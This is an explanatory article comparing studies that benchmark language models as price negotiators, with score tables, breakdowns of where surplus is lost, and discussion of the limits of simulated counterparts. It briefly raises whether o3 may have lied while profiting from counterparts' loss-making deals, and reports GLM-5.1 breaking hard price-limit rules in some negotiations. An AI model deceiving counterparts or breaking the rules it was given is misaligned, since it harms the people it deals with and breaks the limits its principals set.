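After each reply, the policy uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the counterpart's type. It has one advantage over the models, because it sees the counterpart's tone and posture as labels, while a model has to infer them from the wording. Zhang and colleagues present the policy as the best play against this simulator, but don't claim it is the best way to negotiate with people.

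TERMS-Bench reruns a model with more information to find out why it falls short. Suppose the model averages $20 unaided, $22 when given the correct probabilities for each counterpart type, and $27 when told the actual type, while the reference policy averages $30. Of the $10 shortfall, $2 comes from inference (the model judged the evidence poorly), $5 from uncertainty (the evidence did not settle the type), and $3 from control (the model knew the type and still played badly).

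Control accounted for 98% of GPT-4o mini's shortfall, so telling the model about its counterpart hardly helped. For Claude Opus 4.6, inference accounted for 18% of the shortfall, uncertainty for 53% and control for 29%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the shares were 1%, 130% and −31%. The negative control share means that Opus 4.7 beat the reference policy once it knew its counterpart's type.

A control gap near zero doesn't prove that a model uses its information perfectly. Zhang and colleagues note that their reference is only approximate, since they compute it on a grid of possible types and prices. Even an exact reference wouldn't prove it, because the model in that final test learns the counterpart's type and the reference policy never does.

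Comparing the six counterpart families shows a weakness that the total score does not. Candid and Taciturn counterparts set prices by the same rules and differ only in what their messages reveal, and the same is true of Expressive and Strategic ones. All 13 models captured less surplus when the messages gave honest signals about the counterpart's stance, even though this information should have helped them. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much and pressure disrupted their bargaining.

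### Thirteen models and three simple programs

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues wrote three programs that with each offer concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their own limit. The table covers the 1,200 feasible negotiations. Its last column shows the average share of the surplus left to the counterpart, which is the agreement rate minus the agent's surplus efficiency.

| Agent | Surplus efficiency | Agreement rate | Share per deal | Percentage of the reference | Left to the counterpart (arithmetic) |
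|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | **0.694** | 99.3% | 0.699 | 76.3% | 0.299 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 95.1% | **0.721** | **76.8%** | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 72.9% | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.640 | 99.8% | 0.641 | 69.9% | 0.358 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.639 | 99.7% | 0.641 | 69.5% | 0.358 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.618 | 97.5% | 0.633 | 69.1% | 0.357 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 66.6% | 0.386 |
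| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.604 | 98.2% | 0.614 | 67.7% | 0.378 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 65.9% | 0.390 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.597 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 66.7% | 0.374 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 59.4% | 0.463 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.522 | **99.9%** | 0.523 | 56.6% | 0.477 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 0.363 | 22.2% | 0.333 |
| Program conceding 30% | 0.387 | 99.9% | 0.387 | 42.7% | 0.612 |
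| Program conceding 10% | 0.290 | 94.5% | 0.307 | 33.3% | 0.655 |
| Program conceding 1% | 0.273 | 92.2% | 0.296 | 31.3% | 0.649 |

Every model agreed in at least 95% of feasible cases except GPT-4o mini, an older model that all three programs beat. With rates so close to the maximum, agreement is a weak measure of skill. ByteDance's Doubao has the highest agreement rate but ranks twelfth on surplus efficiency. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 ranks twelfth on agreement and first on surplus per deal. Opus 4.6 leads GLM-5.1 on surplus efficiency by less than the margin of error.

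The models rank differently on other measures. Grok 4.20 estimated the counterpart's type most accurately but ranks ninth on surplus efficiency. GLM broke a hard rule, such as the one against offers beyond its own limit, in 1.3% of negotiations, while seven models never did. The project's website, *TERMS-Bench*, publishes the measures separately and gives no overall score.

Scoring both sides changes the ranking again. Because only the price is at stake, ranking by joint surplus is the same as ranking by agreement rate. Doubao comes first and Opus 4.6 fifth, but less than one percentage point separates them. The models differ more in the average share going to the worse-off side, where Doubao leads with 0.477, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.463, while Opus 4.6 drops to eleventh with 0.299 and GLM to twelfth.

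Zhang and colleagues retested 11 models with price histories for 831 Amazon products to check whether the results depended on invented prices. The zone was roughly ten times narrower relative to the permitted price range. Opus 4.6 still led, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order.

### A counterpart with nothing to lose

The program has no welfare, though the last column of the table treats its surplus as a benefit. It also doesn't remember earlier negotiations and can't resent how the agent treats it, so an agent can demand nearly everything at little risk. In the CraigslistBargain experiments, by contrast, people often walked away from stubborn agents.

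The formulas show that the counterpart offers little resistance. If an agent offers a price exactly at the counterpart's limit, which gives the counterpart no surplus at all, a neutral counterpart with an urgency of 0.5 from any of the first four families in the table of counterparts accepts with a probability of 30% in the first round and 48% in the fifth. An agent that kept repeating this offer would have a deal by the fifth round 92% of the time and by the tenth more than 99% of the time (calculated from the published settings). The agent would first have to know the limit, which is hidden. The reference policy, which represents perfect play on this benchmark, doesn't know the limit either, but it still wins roughly nine-tenths of the available surplus, judging by the percentages in the results table.

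The acceptance and pricing formulas also contain no term for what the agent writes, so lies, threats and flattery cannot win it a better price. The score does reward timing and persistence. A model that scores well could still do badly with people, because they can take offence and the simulated counterpart cannot.

Zhang and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. They say their goal is enough control to trace a failure to its cause, "not absolute realism", and this requires a counterpart that follows the same rules with every agent. They base the program's features on research into opening offers, concessions and deadlines, but don't fit it to data on how people bargain. They name studies with people and negotiations over several issues as the next steps. Their choice suits diagnosing weaknesses, such as the loss from honest signals, but gives much less reason to treat surplus efficiency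 as a measure of how an agent should behave.

### Profit and bankruptcy

Two further versions of the benchmark convert prices into money. In the profit version, a merchant buys stock from a supplier and resells it:

profit = units × (resale value − price − fulfilment cost) − overhead

An agent that accepts a bad deal takes a loss, and one that walks away earns the value of its outside option. Over 192 scenarios, Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, while the best fixed-concession program earned $48,776. Opus left 29% of the feasible profit unclaimed, compared with 50% for the program and 80% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini walked away from 66% of its negotiations, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money.

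The bankroll version links 50 negotiations into one session. The agent starts with $100, pays running costs for every period and every round of talks, and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Five of the seven models finished with average balances between $380 and $443 and never went bankrupt. Grok 4.20 averaged $110 and went bankrupt in one of four sessions, while GPT-4o mini averaged about $21 and went bankrupt in two.

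With only four sessions per model, Grok's single bankruptcy is weak evidence of a general problem. Zhang and colleagues say that the strongest model's final balance was about 21 times the weakest's, compared with a 14-fold spread in surplus efficiency, but their results table gives only a 3.7-fold spread. The suppliers follow the same pricing rules as before, which consider only the current negotiation, so bargaining hard with a supplier in one period does not lead to worse terms from it in the next.

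### Five models and the expected trade-off

Counterparts that are themselves language models can make costly mistakes. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (April 2026) counts these mistakes in 15,000 price negotiations between five models, all from 2025 and since superseded. Each of the 25 pairings of buyer and seller bargained over the same 600 products. A beneficial deal was possible for 400 of the products. The results below cover only those 400, and the surplus shares cover only agreed deals. The two figures marked "about" are calculated.

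| Model | Share as buyer | Agreement as buyer | Share as seller | Agreement as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | **47.2%** | **98.0%** | **77.0%** | **95.6%** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest share of the surplus and the highest agreement rate in both roles, although an agent that demands more might be expected to lose more deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up a larger fraction of its remaining surplus each round than any other seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and came last on both measures in that role. Some trade-off remains, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest share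 as a seller but the lowest agreement rate. The instructions advised every model to open aggressively and make smaller concessions over time, so the test partly measures how well each one followed that advice.

o3 closed the most deals and so created the most joint surplus, but how it divided that surplus depended on its role. With failed negotiations counted as zero, o3 averaged 46% of the available surplus as a buyer and left the seller 52%, the most even split of any buyer. As a seller it took 74% and left the buyer 22%, the most uneven split of any seller (calculated from the averages). Sellers set the first price in this study, which helps explain why even a strong buyer got slightly less than half. An egalitarian score would rank the same model first as a buyer and last as a seller.

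When a beneficial deal existed, fewer than 1% of negotiations ended with a model accepting a loss. Losses were more common when no beneficial deal existed. In these no-deal cases, sellers facing o3 as the buyer agreed to a loss-making price 5.0% of the time, or in about 50 of 1,000 cases. GPT-4.1 did so in 11.5% of its no-deal cases against o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 almost never accepted a loss. Such deals reduce total value because the seller loses more than the buyer gains.

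The study attributes these losses to o3's aggressive bargaining, but it did not test that explanation separately or check whether o3 had lied. Whether o3 bargained aggressively or lied, it gained from its counterparts' mistakes. The study ranks models by surplus share multiplied by agreement rate, counting only cases where a good deal exists, so these sales don't affect the ranking. They appear only because the study also records how often a model's counterparts accept a loss.

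The researchers had the same problem when they trained smaller Qwen models. Imitating examples from a stronger model roughly doubled their surplus share but reduced their agreement rate. Reinforcement learning restored the agreement rate but lost some of the surplus gain. The researchers attribute the conflict to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a bad one, and propose an explicit penalty for losses.

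### Nine models and an equilibrium

Liang and Xu's supply-chain study of July 2026 uses a perfect Bayesian equilibrium as its standard of comparison. The goods in its contracts cost $30 each to make and sell for $60 in shops. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. In the equilibrium, each side's strategy is its best response to the other's, given beliefs that it updates correctly from what it observes. TERMS-Bench's reference policy, by contrast, is a best response to one fixed program, which does not try to respond optimally in return.

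The overall agreement rate of 98.9% covers only the 2,160 negotiations, out of 9,840 in the study, in which nine models each faced a copy of themselves. These pairs captured 95.4% of the maximum surplus, before any cost of delay. Of the 4.6 percentage points they missed, poorly chosen contract terms accounted for 2.9, failed talks for 1.1 and loss-making deals for 0.6. As in AgenticPay, the agreement rate does not measure the main source of lost surplus.

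Penalizing delay changes the ranking. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both captured 98.7% of the maximum surplus when delay carried no penalty. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of a deal for each extra round, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 79.3% and Qwen3-Max, the slowest of the nine models, kept 50.8%. The models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the ideal players. Liang and Xu describe the penalty as a stress test, and its size is artificial because a round between language models takes seconds.

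In self-play, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The models also divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. When delay hurt the buyer much more than the seller, the buyer's share was 40%, compared with 13% in equilibrium. When delay hurt the seller much more, the buyer's share was 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the split. But all the factors they tested explain only about 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for roughly 14% of the total.

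Most of the loss-making deals came from two models without built-in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o mini's pairs made such deals in 36.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B's in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that does reason before answering. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods. In TERMS-Bench's main test, GPT-4o mini never broke its own price limit in 1,800 negotiations. That test only required it to compare two prices, whereas the buyer in the supply-chain study had to estimate revenue from uncertain demand. Staying within a price limit in price-only negotiations therefore does not guarantee that a model will avoid losses on more complicated contracts.

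When the leading models from the three companies negotiated with one another, Gemini 3 Pro took the largest share in both roles, 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Its share as a buyer was also the furthest from the equilibrium share, which is what a player can expect from an ideal opponent. It exceeded that share by 21.5 percentage points, so its opponents conceded more than an ideal opponent would.
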